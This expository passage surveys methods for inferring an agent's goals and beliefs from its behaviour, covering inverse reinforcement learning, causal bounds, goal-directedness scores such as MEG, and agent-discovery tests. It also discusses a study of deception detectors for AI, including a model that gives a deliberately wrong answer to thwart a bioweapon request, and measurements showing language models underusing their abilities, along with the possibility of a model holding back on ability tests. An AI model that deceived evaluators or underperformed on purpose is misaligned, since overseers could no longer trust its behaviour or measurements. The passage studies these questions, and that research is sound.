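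An observer can infer more about a robot's preferences by assuming how often robots know the layout. Suppose the observer thinks that an optimal robot is equally likely to prefer either place and has a 90% chance of knowing where things are. After seeing it go left, the observer should be 90% confident that it prefers the workbench. If the robot's camera is off, it never learns where it has ended up, so a hundred more trips to the left leave that figure at 90%.

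### Observations that tell a false belief from a different goal

With the camera on, the trips are more informative. A robot that wants the cupboard and arrives at the workbench sees its mistake and goes right next time, so 97 trips to the left out of 100 are strong evidence that it likes the workbench. If the robot could leave a destination, one trip might be enough, because it would turn around if it found the wrong thing. The observer could also open both doors before the robot sets off. A robot that switches from left to right after seeing the layout probably wants the cupboard and was wrong about the layout.

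These tests assume that the robot learns from what it sees and that its goal stays the same while it learns. A robot that wants the cupboard but ignores its camera would go left forever. A robot that starts wanting the cupboard when it sees it would switch to the right, even though it was never mistaken. Both seem unlikely, but behavior alone doesn't rule them out.

The observer could also give the robot a goal. If the robot follows instructions and goes left when told to fetch something from the cupboard, it believes the cupboard is on the left.

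### Assuming the beliefs, or assuming the goal

Economists face the same problem when they study people's choices. Rawat and Rust write the policy as a function of the discount factor, the reward and the agent's subjective beliefs about the dynamics, and show that the policy doesn't determine these three inputs without further restrictions. With 100 states and 4 actions, a policy has 300 free probabilities, while the beliefs alone have 39,600.

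The usual remedy is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs equal the true probabilities, which an econometrician can estimate from data. For the robot, this means keeping only the top row of the table. Rawat and Rust note that "model-free" methods also make this assumption implicitly. These methods learn from recorded transitions without estimating the dynamics, so they don't require a researcher to specify the agent's beliefs.

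Sometimes it is more reasonable to assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis in which Axel Anderson, Rust and colleagues gave the server a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, and with some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers can infer from the servers' choices of direction how they think each direction affects their chances of winning. Anderson and colleagues argue that professionals serve suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted. But a server with accurate beliefs who failed to work out the best serve might make the same choices, and Rawat and Rust say there is relatively little work on telling these explanations apart.

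An observer who can set many goals can learn much more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. Their method derives the model from a policy and known goals. The observer sets goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and the agent's choice shows which it thinks is more likely to succeed. On the slippery floor, for example, the robot might have to commit to either at most 7 or more than 7 successes in its next 10 attempts to reach the workbench. By varying the threshold, the observer can find where the robot switches from one option to the other, which reveals roughly how often it expects to slip.

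Suppose the agent achieves every goal made up of at most n subgoals with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that the observer can then recover each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.8, n = 50 and δ = 0.04, the error is at most about 0.08. The theorem requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, so the robot would have to be able to drive back. It also requires goals with more than one step, because an agent that is optimal only for the immediate results of its actions need not reveal anything about the dynamics.

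The theorem recovers the true dynamics because it assumes that the agent actually achieves its goals. If the observer assumes only that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Goldie and Richens, 2026) proves a related result for agents that have learned the values of actions under a rich enough set of known rewards. These values determine a unique model of the environment, but recovering it requires access to the values as well as the behavior.

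All of this depends on the agent adopting the goals it receives. A robot with its own goal might know the layout and still go left when sent to the cupboard, because it would rather be at the workbench.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

An observer who assumes neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs can assign probabilities to combinations of the two. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for simulated people walking through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Each possible person has a utility for every restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, a rate of hyperbolic discounting and a level of random noise. Some discount naively and don't foresee that they will give in to temptation, while sophisticated discounters plan around it. The method starts from a uniform prior over each feature,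 calculates how likely each possible person would be to take the observed path, and updates by Bayes' rule.

In one scene, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe. They may be avoiding the temptation of a donut store on the shorter route, or they may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop on the long route was closed. The inferred probabilities show the same trade-off as the robot's table. If the person was confident that the noodle shop was open, they probably like noodles a lot, but if they knew it was closed, the path gives no information about how much they like them. When 40 participants wrote their own explanations of this scene, their three most common kinds of explanation matched the model's top three, and false beliefs ranked above avoiding temptation.

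In another test, a person ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts, whereas Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. Of 50 participants, 54% also judged that the person preferred the cafe, but the margin of error was 7 points, so people in general may well be evenly split.

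The model's agreement with human judges shows that it interprets behavior roughly as people do, but people can all make the same mistake. The results also depend on the prior. When Evans and colleagues gave very noisy behavior a lower prior probability, the 59% increased. More observations would reduce this dependence only if the competing explanations predicted different behavior. They would, for example, if the person came back the next day knowing that the noodle shop was closed.

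Richer data can reduce the need for such a prior. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider people who compare short recordings of an agent's behavior. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid quickly. One recording shows the robot taking a step toward the left edge, and the other shows it taking two steps toward the treasure. A person who wrongly thinks that the left edge connects to the right one will prefer the single step. An observer who assumes that the person knows the map will infer that the person wants the robot at the left edge.

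Marklund and Van Roy avoid this error by scoring each recording as

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T),

where r is the person's reward function and V(s_T) is the person's own estimate of the rewards that will follow the final state. The mistake about the map then goes into V and leaves r unaffected. They prove that if a pair of functions r and V reproduces all of the person's comparisons, r also ranks complete futures as the person would, even if the person's beliefs are false.

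The comparisons can do this because two recordings may end in the same state. V is then the same for both, so any preference between them must come from the rewards. An agent's policy doesn't isolate the rewards in this way, because each choice of action depends on both the immediate reward and the expected future. The proof assumes that people judge recordings by what they expect to happen next, and that they expect the effects of the starting point to wear off eventually. The second assumption fails for someone who knows that the robot will stay forever wherever it arrives.

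### An agent that is right about everything it has seen

An agent with long experience of its environment can predict everything correctly there and still hold beliefs about changed conditions that its behavior doesn't reveal, so assuming rational expectations doesn't solve the problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can infer in this case.

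One approach is to model the agent as acting on an internal *structural causal model*, a set of variables that are each computed by a function of other variables and hidden random factors. The variables include the agent's decision, the information it has when deciding, and a utility Y between 0 and 1. The agent makes the decision with the highest expected Y according to this model. The model only has to account for the agent's behavior and may not correspond to anything inside the agent.

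The agent is *grounded* in an environment if its internal model gives the right probabilities for all the variables after every possible decision. Bellot and colleagues suggest that this may be a reasonable assumption about a system trained by reinforcement learning in that environment. A robot that looks for the cupboard on the left is not grounded. The observer sees the right probabilities, including those of Y, and wants to predict what the agent will do when something changes.

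An agent is *weakly predictable* after the change if at least one decision is suboptimal under every internal model that fits the data, so the observer can rule it out. It is *strongly predictable* if one decision is uniquely optimal under all of these models. With only two decisions, ruling out one leaves the other, so the two properties are equivalent.

Theorem 1 covers a change that fixes some variables Z at values z, such as a drug that holds a patient's blood pressure at a certain level. Let c be the information the agent has when it decides. Before the change, if the agent always made decision d, Z would have the value z and the information would be c in some share m_d of cases. Let y_d be the average of Y in those cases, and let u_d be the share of all cases in which Z would have some other value. The worst that d could do after the change is

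worst(d) = m_d × y_d / (m_d + u_d),

and the best that another decision d* could do is

best(d*) = (m_d* × y_d* + u_d*) / (m_d* + u_d*).

The observer can rule out d* if and only if worst(d) is greater than best(d*) for some d. Cases in which Z already had the value z show what each decision leads to at that value. In the remaining cases, which make up the u terms, Z had some other value, and nobody saw what would have happened at z. The theorem counts all of these as failures for d and successes for d*. If the agent has no information c to go on, m and u add up to 1 for each decision, and the condition becomes

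m_d × y_d > m_d* × y_d* + u_d*.

In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure Z is at level 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if the patient does well. There are five equally common types of patient, which the observer can't tell apart. Models A and B are two internal models the AI might have. In the table, each pair of numbers gives Y under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1.

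| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Y at usual pressure, both models | Y with pressure fixed at 1, model A | Y with pressure fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit everything that happens at patients' usual blood pressure, and treatment 1 is better there under both. If a second drug fixes the pressure at level 1, treatment 1 is still better under model A, but treatment 0 is better under model B. The models differ only in the rows for types 2, 3 and 5, whose pressure was never at level 1.

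The theorem gives the limits without the table. Under treatment 1, the 40% of patients whose pressure was already at level 1 all did well, so treatment 1's average after the change is at least 0.4. Under treatment 0, half of those patients did well, which is 20% of the total, and the other 60% might all do well, so treatment 0's average is at most 0.8. Treatment 1 could therefore be worse by 0.4, which gives the bound of −0.4. Treatment 0 averages at least 0.2 and treatment 1 at most 1, so treatment 0 could be worse by 0.8, which gives the bound of −0.8. Both bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. But the data narrow the possible advantage of treatment 1 from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8.

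With different data, the observer could rule out one treatment. Suppose 90% of patients already had a pressure of 1, and that 70% of all patients had this pressure and did well under treatment 1, compared with 20% under treatment 0. After the change, treatment 1 would then have a success rate of at least 70% and treatment 0 at most 30%, so the agent would not choose treatment 0. If neither treatment affects blood pressure and the agent has no other information, the observer can rule out a treatment only when more than half of the patients already have the pressure that the drug imposes. At 40%, the observer could not do so even if every patient did well under one treatment and none did under the other.

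Watching the agent in more environments where it is grounded tightens the bounds, and relaxing the grounding assumption loosens them. When Bellot and colleagues let the AI's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total, the bounds fell to −0.55 and −0.88. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, no data can rule out any decision.

Bellot and colleagues treat the agent's utility as observed, so all the uncertainty in this example comes from its beliefs. They also consider a medical AI that has learned to pursue its own notion of health instead of the measured outcome. If this notion agrees with a good measured outcome at least 90% of the time, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer assumes nothing about this relationship, both bounds are −1, and the observer can't learn anything from the AI's behavior about what it will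 do after the change.

Some beliefs remain hidden even when the observer knows the utility. Suppose an agent's decision gives patients in one group an average outcome of 0.4, and we want to know what average it thinks the same patients would have had if they had belonged to another group. According to Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 5, its behavior is compatible with any answer from 0 to 1. The agent could believe its decisions are perfectly fair in this sense or very unfair, and behave the same way.

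### Language models and the missing drives

We often infer what others believe by assuming we know their goals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe desires, beliefs and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us predict the third. We are fairly sure of animals' main drives, which the paper summarizes as the "four Fs" (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating). If a hungry dog ignores a bowl of food behind a door, it probably doesn't know the food is there.

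Smith and colleagues argue that we lack this starting point with language models, because it is unclear what drives they have, if any. An observer sees what the model does but often knows neither its beliefs nor its goals. Smith and colleagues compare the obvious candidate for a drive, reducing the error that training penalizes, to the claim that every animal's goal is to maximize its genetic fitness. Even if that claim were true in some sense, we don't expect animals to think about their genetic fitness.

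Smith and colleagues raise the problem because researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive to test a lie detector. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says a correct answer will help them make a bioweapon, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. A wrong letter looks like an attempt to mislead the user, but Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, frequently went on to explain that its answer was meant to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think the model was more likely combining a refusal with the instruction to give a letter than trying to deceive the user and doing it badly.

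With the robot, it worked to change what the agent believed and see whether its actions changed. This is harder with a language model because a prompt can change the model's goal as well as its beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini, another Google model, that it was a different model called Qwen, they found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen, and they took this as a real change of belief. When they gave it fictional scenarios from a test of honesty and then said that it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to identifying itself as Gemini, so it may have treated the scenarios as instructions to play a part. An experimenter who describes a situation to a model therefore can't be sure whether the description has given it a new belief or a new task.

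The argument is weaker for everyday use. Smith and colleagues point out that programmers often predict a model's output by assuming it is wrong about which software they use, and they fix the problem by correcting the prompt. This works because the programmer's request supplies the goal. It doesn't help determine whether the model has a goal besides the one in its instructions.

Smith and colleagues suggest that models that take actions, such as coding agents, may be easier to interpret than models that only talk, because an action that contradicts a statement is better evidence than two conflicting statements. If a robot says the cupboard is empty and then goes there to fetch a tool, it probably didn't believe what it said. But it might have learned about the tool after it spoke, so the observer would need to know what it saw in between.

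## Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

Programmers often predict a language model's output by treating the model as if it wanted to complete their request, and these predictions can be right whatever goes on inside the model. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held more generally that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behavior. He called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*, and contrasted it with the *physical stance*, in which we predict behavior from a system's parts and the laws of physics.

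In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare mechanical and goal-based explanations of a stone, a thermostat and a program that plays go. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, while Newtonian physics does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it heats when the temperature is too low" and "it tries to keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A mechanical explanation of the go program would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts well.

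On Dennett's view, an observer can measure how well a stated reward predicts a policy without having to find the one true reward. Many rewards can predict a policy equally well, so a good result for one isn't evidence against the others.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It is computed from a policy, a model of how actions affect the world, and a utility function, which plays the same role as a reward function.

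To measure how well a utility function predicts behavior, we first need to specify what behavior it predicts. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that some policy can reach, not just the optimal level, because an agent can pursue a goal clumsily. At each level, they take the most random policy that reaches exactly that level, meaning the one with the highest entropy. This policy assumes nothing about the agent except how successful it is at the goal.

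In a Markov decision process, there is exactly one such policy at each level, and together they form the family of entropy-regularized policies:

π_β(a | s) is proportional to exp(β × Q_β(s, a)),

where Q_β(s, a) is the action's value, including the bonus for future unpredictability, and β is a *rationality parameter*, the inverse of a temperature. At β = 0 the policy is uniformly random. As β grows, the policy approaches the optimal one. If β is negative, the policy favors worse actions, and as β goes to minus infinity it approaches the worst policy possible.

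The score compares the best prediction in the family with a random guess:

MEG = max over β of the expected sum, over the agent's decisions, of [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k)],

where k is the number of available actions and the expectation is over the agent's actual behavior. To find the best β, MacDermott and colleagues raise it when the agent earns more utility than π_β does and lower it when the agent earns less. A uniformly random policy scores 0. Each decision can add at most log k, so agents that face more decisions, or more options, can reach higher scores.

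MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse in the middle of a short corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees it and goes toward it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. With β = log 2, the family's policy goes toward the cheese with probability 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which matches the mouse. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives log 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. For a mouse that always goes toward the cheese, the prediction improves as β grows. In the limit, the average logarithm is 0 and the score is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

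The robot's choice between the workbench and the cupboard works the same way. With a utility of 1 for reaching the workbench, the robot scores 0.69 if it always goes left, 0.56 if it goes left on 97% of trips, and 0.11 if it goes left on 73%.

Potential shaping doesn't affect the score because it doesn't change how a utility ranks policies. Two utilities that rank all policies the same way produce the same family of policies, since the most random policy at a given level of success under one is also the most random at the matching level under the other.

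For an optimal agent, the score doesn't reduce the remaining ambiguity. Suppose the robot can also go to the window, and always goes to the workbench. Every utility that puts the workbench strictly first gets the maximum score of log 3 = 1.10, whether it ranks the cupboard above the window or below it. A noisy robot's errors do give information about how it ranks the other two places. If it goes to the workbench, cupboard and window 51%, 31% and 19% of the time, a utility that assigns them values of 1, 0.5 and 0 scores 0.08, and swapping the last two values lowers the score to 0.03.

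However, the agent's errors have to be the kind that the family expects. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on CliffWorld, a grid where an agent gets 10 for standing on a goal square, −10 for falling off a cliff and −1 anywhere else, and where wind sometimes pushes it toward the cliff. When the agent took random actions on 10% of steps, the environment's own reward scored 2.4. They also used a neural network to search for the utility that best predicted the behavior, and it found one that scored 26.1. A goal that the agent was not built to pursue therefore predicted its behavior far better than the environment's reward did. The likely reason is that an entropy-regularized agent errs least where errors lose the most reward, while these agents erred just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere.

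### Keeping the agent's actions out of the goal

If the utility could depend on the agent's actions, every deterministic agent would get the maximum score, because a utility function could reward exactly the actions its policy takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer choose which variables the utility may depend on, and leaving out the agent's own actions. They mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative.

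Suppose two doors lead to the workbench and the robot always uses the first one. It now has three actions: the first door, the second door and going right. A utility over actions predicts the robot perfectly and scores log 3 = 1.10. A utility over destinations can't favor one door over the other, so at best it gives each door probability one half and scores log 3 − log 2 = 0.41. The observer learns that the robot's destination explains some of its behavior but not all of it.

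The restriction helps less when every action leads to a different state, since a utility function over states can then reward the agent for whatever it does. In the original example, left always leads to the workbench and right to the cupboard, so excluding actions from the utility function changes nothing. A language model is an extreme case, because every token it writes becomes part of its state. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would not be very informative. The variables would have to describe something the text affects, such as whether a program runs or what a user does next.

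Leaving out a variable that matters can make the score misleadingly low. For example, an agent that follows instructions pursues different outcomes on different occasions, so its utility has to depend on the instruction as well as the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence that a given set of variables provides, and warn that a low score does not necessarily mean the agent has no goals.

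Even with the right variables, a high score for a goal doesn't show that the agent wants it for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a target only through some intermediate variables, the agent scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. Suppose the robot goes to the workbench only to get a tool, and whether it gets one depends only on where it arrives. Its score for reaching the workbench is then at least as high as its score for getting the tool. This result helps an observer who can't predict consequences far into the future, since they can look for evidence of a goal for next week in how the agent affects tomorrow.

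### The same score for the opposite goal

The family includes negative values of β, so a utility can also predict the behavior of an agent that does badly according to it. A robot that always avoids the cupboard goes left every time. If the utility is 1 for reaching the cupboard, the worst policy in the family predicts this behavior perfectly, so the robot scores 0.69 for the cupboard as well as for the workbench. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying any utility by a nonzero number, including a negative one, does not change the score.

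They explain this property in a footnote. The score measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance on a utility is an accident, and always missing the cupboard is as unlikely to be an accident as always reaching it. The score therefore shows that the cupboard, or something tied to it, affects the robot's behavior, but not whether the robot seeks or avoids the cupboard.

The same footnote offers a correction, which is to multiply the score by the sign of

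(agent's expected utility) − (expected utility of a uniformly random policy).

With this correction, the robot scores 0.69 for the workbench and −0.69 for the cupboard, which matches how most people would describe its behavior. But the behavior itself doesn't justify the correction, because the sign-flipped planner and reward fit the robot's trips just as well. The correction in effect assumes that the agent does better than chance at its own goal, a normative assumption about the planner. This assumption is mild, but it fails for a robot that wants the cupboard and wrongly believes the cupboard is on the left. That robot goes left to reach the cupboard and scores −0.69 for that goal.

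### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with random behavior, while Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett's two stances, compare a goal with a mechanical explanation. A *device* is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An *agent* has a goal and usually takes the best action for it, but errs at an unknown rate. The observer initially assigns half the probability to devices and half to agents, divides each half among the candidates of that kind, and updates by Bayes' rule as the system acts.

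The test used paths through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The devices could react only to the square in front of them and to their own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Each agent's goal was to reach one particular balloon. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each kind of explanation assigned to the path, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

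| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Toward one balloon, then to another, if agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| The same path, if agents may not switch goals | 64.5 | 92.1 | device |
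| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, narrowly |

The verdicts mostly match intuition, but one path gets opposite verdicts depending on whether the observer allows agents to change their minds.

The method cannot determine from the robot's trips whether the robot is an agent or a device. With only two options, a device that goes left 97% of the time behaves exactly like an agent that wants the workbench and errs 3% of the time. The two kinds of explanation assign equal probability to any record of trips, so the probability that the robot is an agent stays at 50% however many trips are observed. The sign problem also arises, because Orseau and colleagues allow error rates of up to 100%, so an agent that wants the cupboard and errs on 97% of its trips fits equally well. The problem is less severe in the grid, where several wrong moves are usually available at each step and a consistently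 mistaken agent would scatter its moves.

Orseau and colleagues considered using a simplicity prior over all possible programs, but any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a fixed-length program that does the planning. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about degenerate pairs relies on a similar construction. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing computing time as well. They add that this could make everything look like an agent, since their method doesn't penalize agents for planning, and that an extra penalty on goals could compensate. Whether an observer classified a borderline system as an agent would then depend on the size of that extra penalty.

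*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares the probability of getting a policy by optimizing a randomly drawn reward with the probability of drawing that policy at random. In a variant, most of the randomly drawn rewards are close to zero, so that a good policy has to plan further ahead. A policy that is optimal for many rewards gets high odds of having come from optimization. This is a sensible response to the copying reward, because being optimal for some reward is not enough to get high odds. The robot's odds are even, since it goes left under half of all random rewards and half of all deterministic policies.

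The odds are more informative in larger environments. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 environments with 10 states and 4 actions, chose optimal policies in half of them and random policies in the rest, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in place, followed by how many states it kept within reach, which tended to be higher for optimal policies. The odds therefore give some evidence of whether a policy came from optimization, but not of which reward it was optimized for.

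Some researchers doubt that behavior can separate agents from other systems at all. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024), an observer ascribes to a system both a goal and beliefs about its surroundings, and the system counts as rational if it maximizes the probability of reaching the goal at least once. Every system has such a description, although it may be trivial. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the only optimal policy for some combination of goal and environment. Some description therefore exactly predicts a stone, or a robot that always goes left. No description exactly predicts a robot that goes left 73% of the time unless the observer assumes some limit on the robot's abilities, as MEG does by allowing imperfect competence. *Interpreting systems as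 solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with beliefs and a goal instead of comparing predictions, which requires knowledge of the system's internal states.

### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues' method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that fits a pipe blocks the water as well as any agent could, so this behavior alone can't distinguish the two. *Discovering Agents* also argues that the method can't work in very simple settings, where every behavior can be described as briefly as a goal. It instead proposes calling a system an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

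In their version of the mouse example, the floor is icy. The mouse moves in its chosen direction 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. An experimenter can move the cheese to the left on most trials, give the mouse time to learn, and see whether it changes direction. If so, the cheese's location influences the mouse's choice. To find out whether the mouse cares about being on the right for its own sake, the experimenter can make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. A mouse that cares only about cheese then stops reacting to changes in the ice. Such experiments can separate ends from means, which MEG's scores do not do.

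If someone swapped the workbench and the cupboard and let the robot discover the change, a robot that wanted the workbench would start going right, while one with jammed steering would still go left. But a robot that always chose the worst option would switch sides too. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct agents, decisions and goals, but they assume that every agent maximizes its expected utility after every intervention, which excludes the robot that chooses the worst option. They also assume that the experimenters can change how each variable depends on its causes, and that the agent learns of each change.

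The definition gives unexpected results for trained systems. An existing thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But a designer who knew about the change would have built it differently, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. They likewise count reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer learns.

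A language model with fixed weights can still respond to new conditions in its prompt. In Arghal and colleagues' grid experiments, the model picked up the key in every run when the key opened a door on the way to the target, compared with 17% of runs when the key opened nothing. Its tendency to pick up keys therefore depended mostly on whether they opened a door. The model also performed about equally well when the researchers rotated or mirrored the grids or swapped the start with the target, so a habit of moving in particular directions doesn't explain its success.

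MacDermott and colleagues criticize Kenton and colleagues' procedure because its result depends on which variables the modeler labels as changeable mechanisms. The same mouse can be modeled with or without these labels, and the procedure finds an agent only when they are present. It also determines only whether there is an agent, while MEG measures a degree of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues consider MEG's main drawback to be that its score may not hold outside the conditions in which the agent was observed. Two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different parts of the world and get very different scores. They suggest also computing MEG under interventions, but leave this to future work.

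### Separating effort from ability

MEG's single number β doesn't distinguish an agent that isn't trying from one that isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure ability separately and ask how much of it a model uses. Their score is

GD = (model's return − random return) / (best return possible with the model's abilities − random return),

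where each return is an average. Suppose that stacking two random blocks gives a tower of 15 cm, that a model could reach 17 cm by making full use of its abilities, and that it actually reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model can score 1 on a task it does badly, and a negative score means that it does worse than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had an error of about 10%. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers gave it a separate task in which it only had to estimate one block's height. They then simulated the towers it would have built if its estimates during the main task had been equally good. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random interference and irrelevant Wikipedia passages.

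"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025 and found that most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. The length of the text the models had to process did not explain the drop. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers made a tower collapse and counted how often each model rebuilt it. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still performed well below its abilities.

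The consistent ranking is evidence that the score reflects something about the models and not only the tasks. But the method assumes that a model tries harder on the small tasks that measure its ability. A model that held back there too would appear less able, so its score on the main task would be too high. A second limit, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, is that they measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, which could conflict with careful measuring. A model could therefore score low on building tall towers while strongly pursuing something else.

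### Is the measurement objective?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its objections concern cases where the agent can't affect whether it achieves the goal. If a mouse is in a corridor with no cheese, all policies do equally well at getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. The same happens if the mouse is a stone that can't move, or if the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

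MEG gives every policy a score of 0 in the first two cases, since MacDermott and colleagues' proof shows that an agent can't score above 0 for a utility it has no influence on. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest score available, so all behaviors count as equally goal-directed. This is a problem only if 0 is read as proof that the mouse doesn't want cheese. A score of 0 is correct if it means that there is no evidence, since the mouse might run for cheese as soon as some appeared. Everitt and colleagues' score would be undefined in an empty corridor (zero divided by zero), so it couldn't be mistaken for a finding. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) addresses the problem more explicitly by calculating the gap between the best and worst policies for reaching a goal and treating behavior as weak evidence of intention where the gap is small. An observer could report this gap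 alongside any of the other scores.

The black hole case is harder because the score depends on which variables the utility is defined over. If the utility depends only on whether the mouse falls in, the score is 0. If it can also depend on how soon the mouse falls in, and one direction is quicker, the score may be positive.

The objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard state the problem generally: an observer has to tell whether an agent is pursuing a state described by some list of statements or the state described by that list plus one more statement. MacDermott and colleagues' own experiment shows how MEG scores such cases. They enlarged CliffWorld's goal region from one square to four and computed the score of the optimal policy each time.

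| Squares in the goal region | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best-predicting utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With more goal squares, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing that goal. The best-predicting utility kept a high score because it rewarded only the nearest goal squares, which were the ones the policy headed for. In the top row it should have scored at least as high as the environment's reward, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the best utility. With four squares, the narrow description scored almost twice as high as the true one, although the policy was optimal for all four. MEG can rank descriptions of a goal, but it gives the highest score to the narrowest one that fits what the agent did.

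Interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues can distinguish any two descriptions of a goal that imply different behavior in some situation. For example, an agent that also valued the other goal squares would go to them if an experimenter blocked the nearest ones and gave it time to adapt. An experimenter could likewise replace the mouse's cheese with cream cheese. Each experiment rules out some descriptions but leaves finer ones open, so the observer has to decide which distinctions matter.

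Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measures assume a single agent in an environment that doesn't react to it. In their example, two mice compete for cheese that both can smell, and each can see the other's moves. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, while the other may be reasoning about the first in the same way. MEG still applies to one mouse if the other follows a fixed rule, because the second mouse is then part of the first one's environment. If the second mouse adjusts its strategy, there is no fixed environment in which to calculate the family of policies.

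Kenton and colleagues' procedure does allow for several agents. They apply it to a learning system in which one component chooses actions and another predicts the resulting rewards, and it correctly identifies two agents with different goals. The procedure assumes that every agent responds optimally to the others. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that finding these responses becomes exponentially harder as the number of possible decisions grows, so the procedure works for small systems but probably not for a market or a large group of AI agents.

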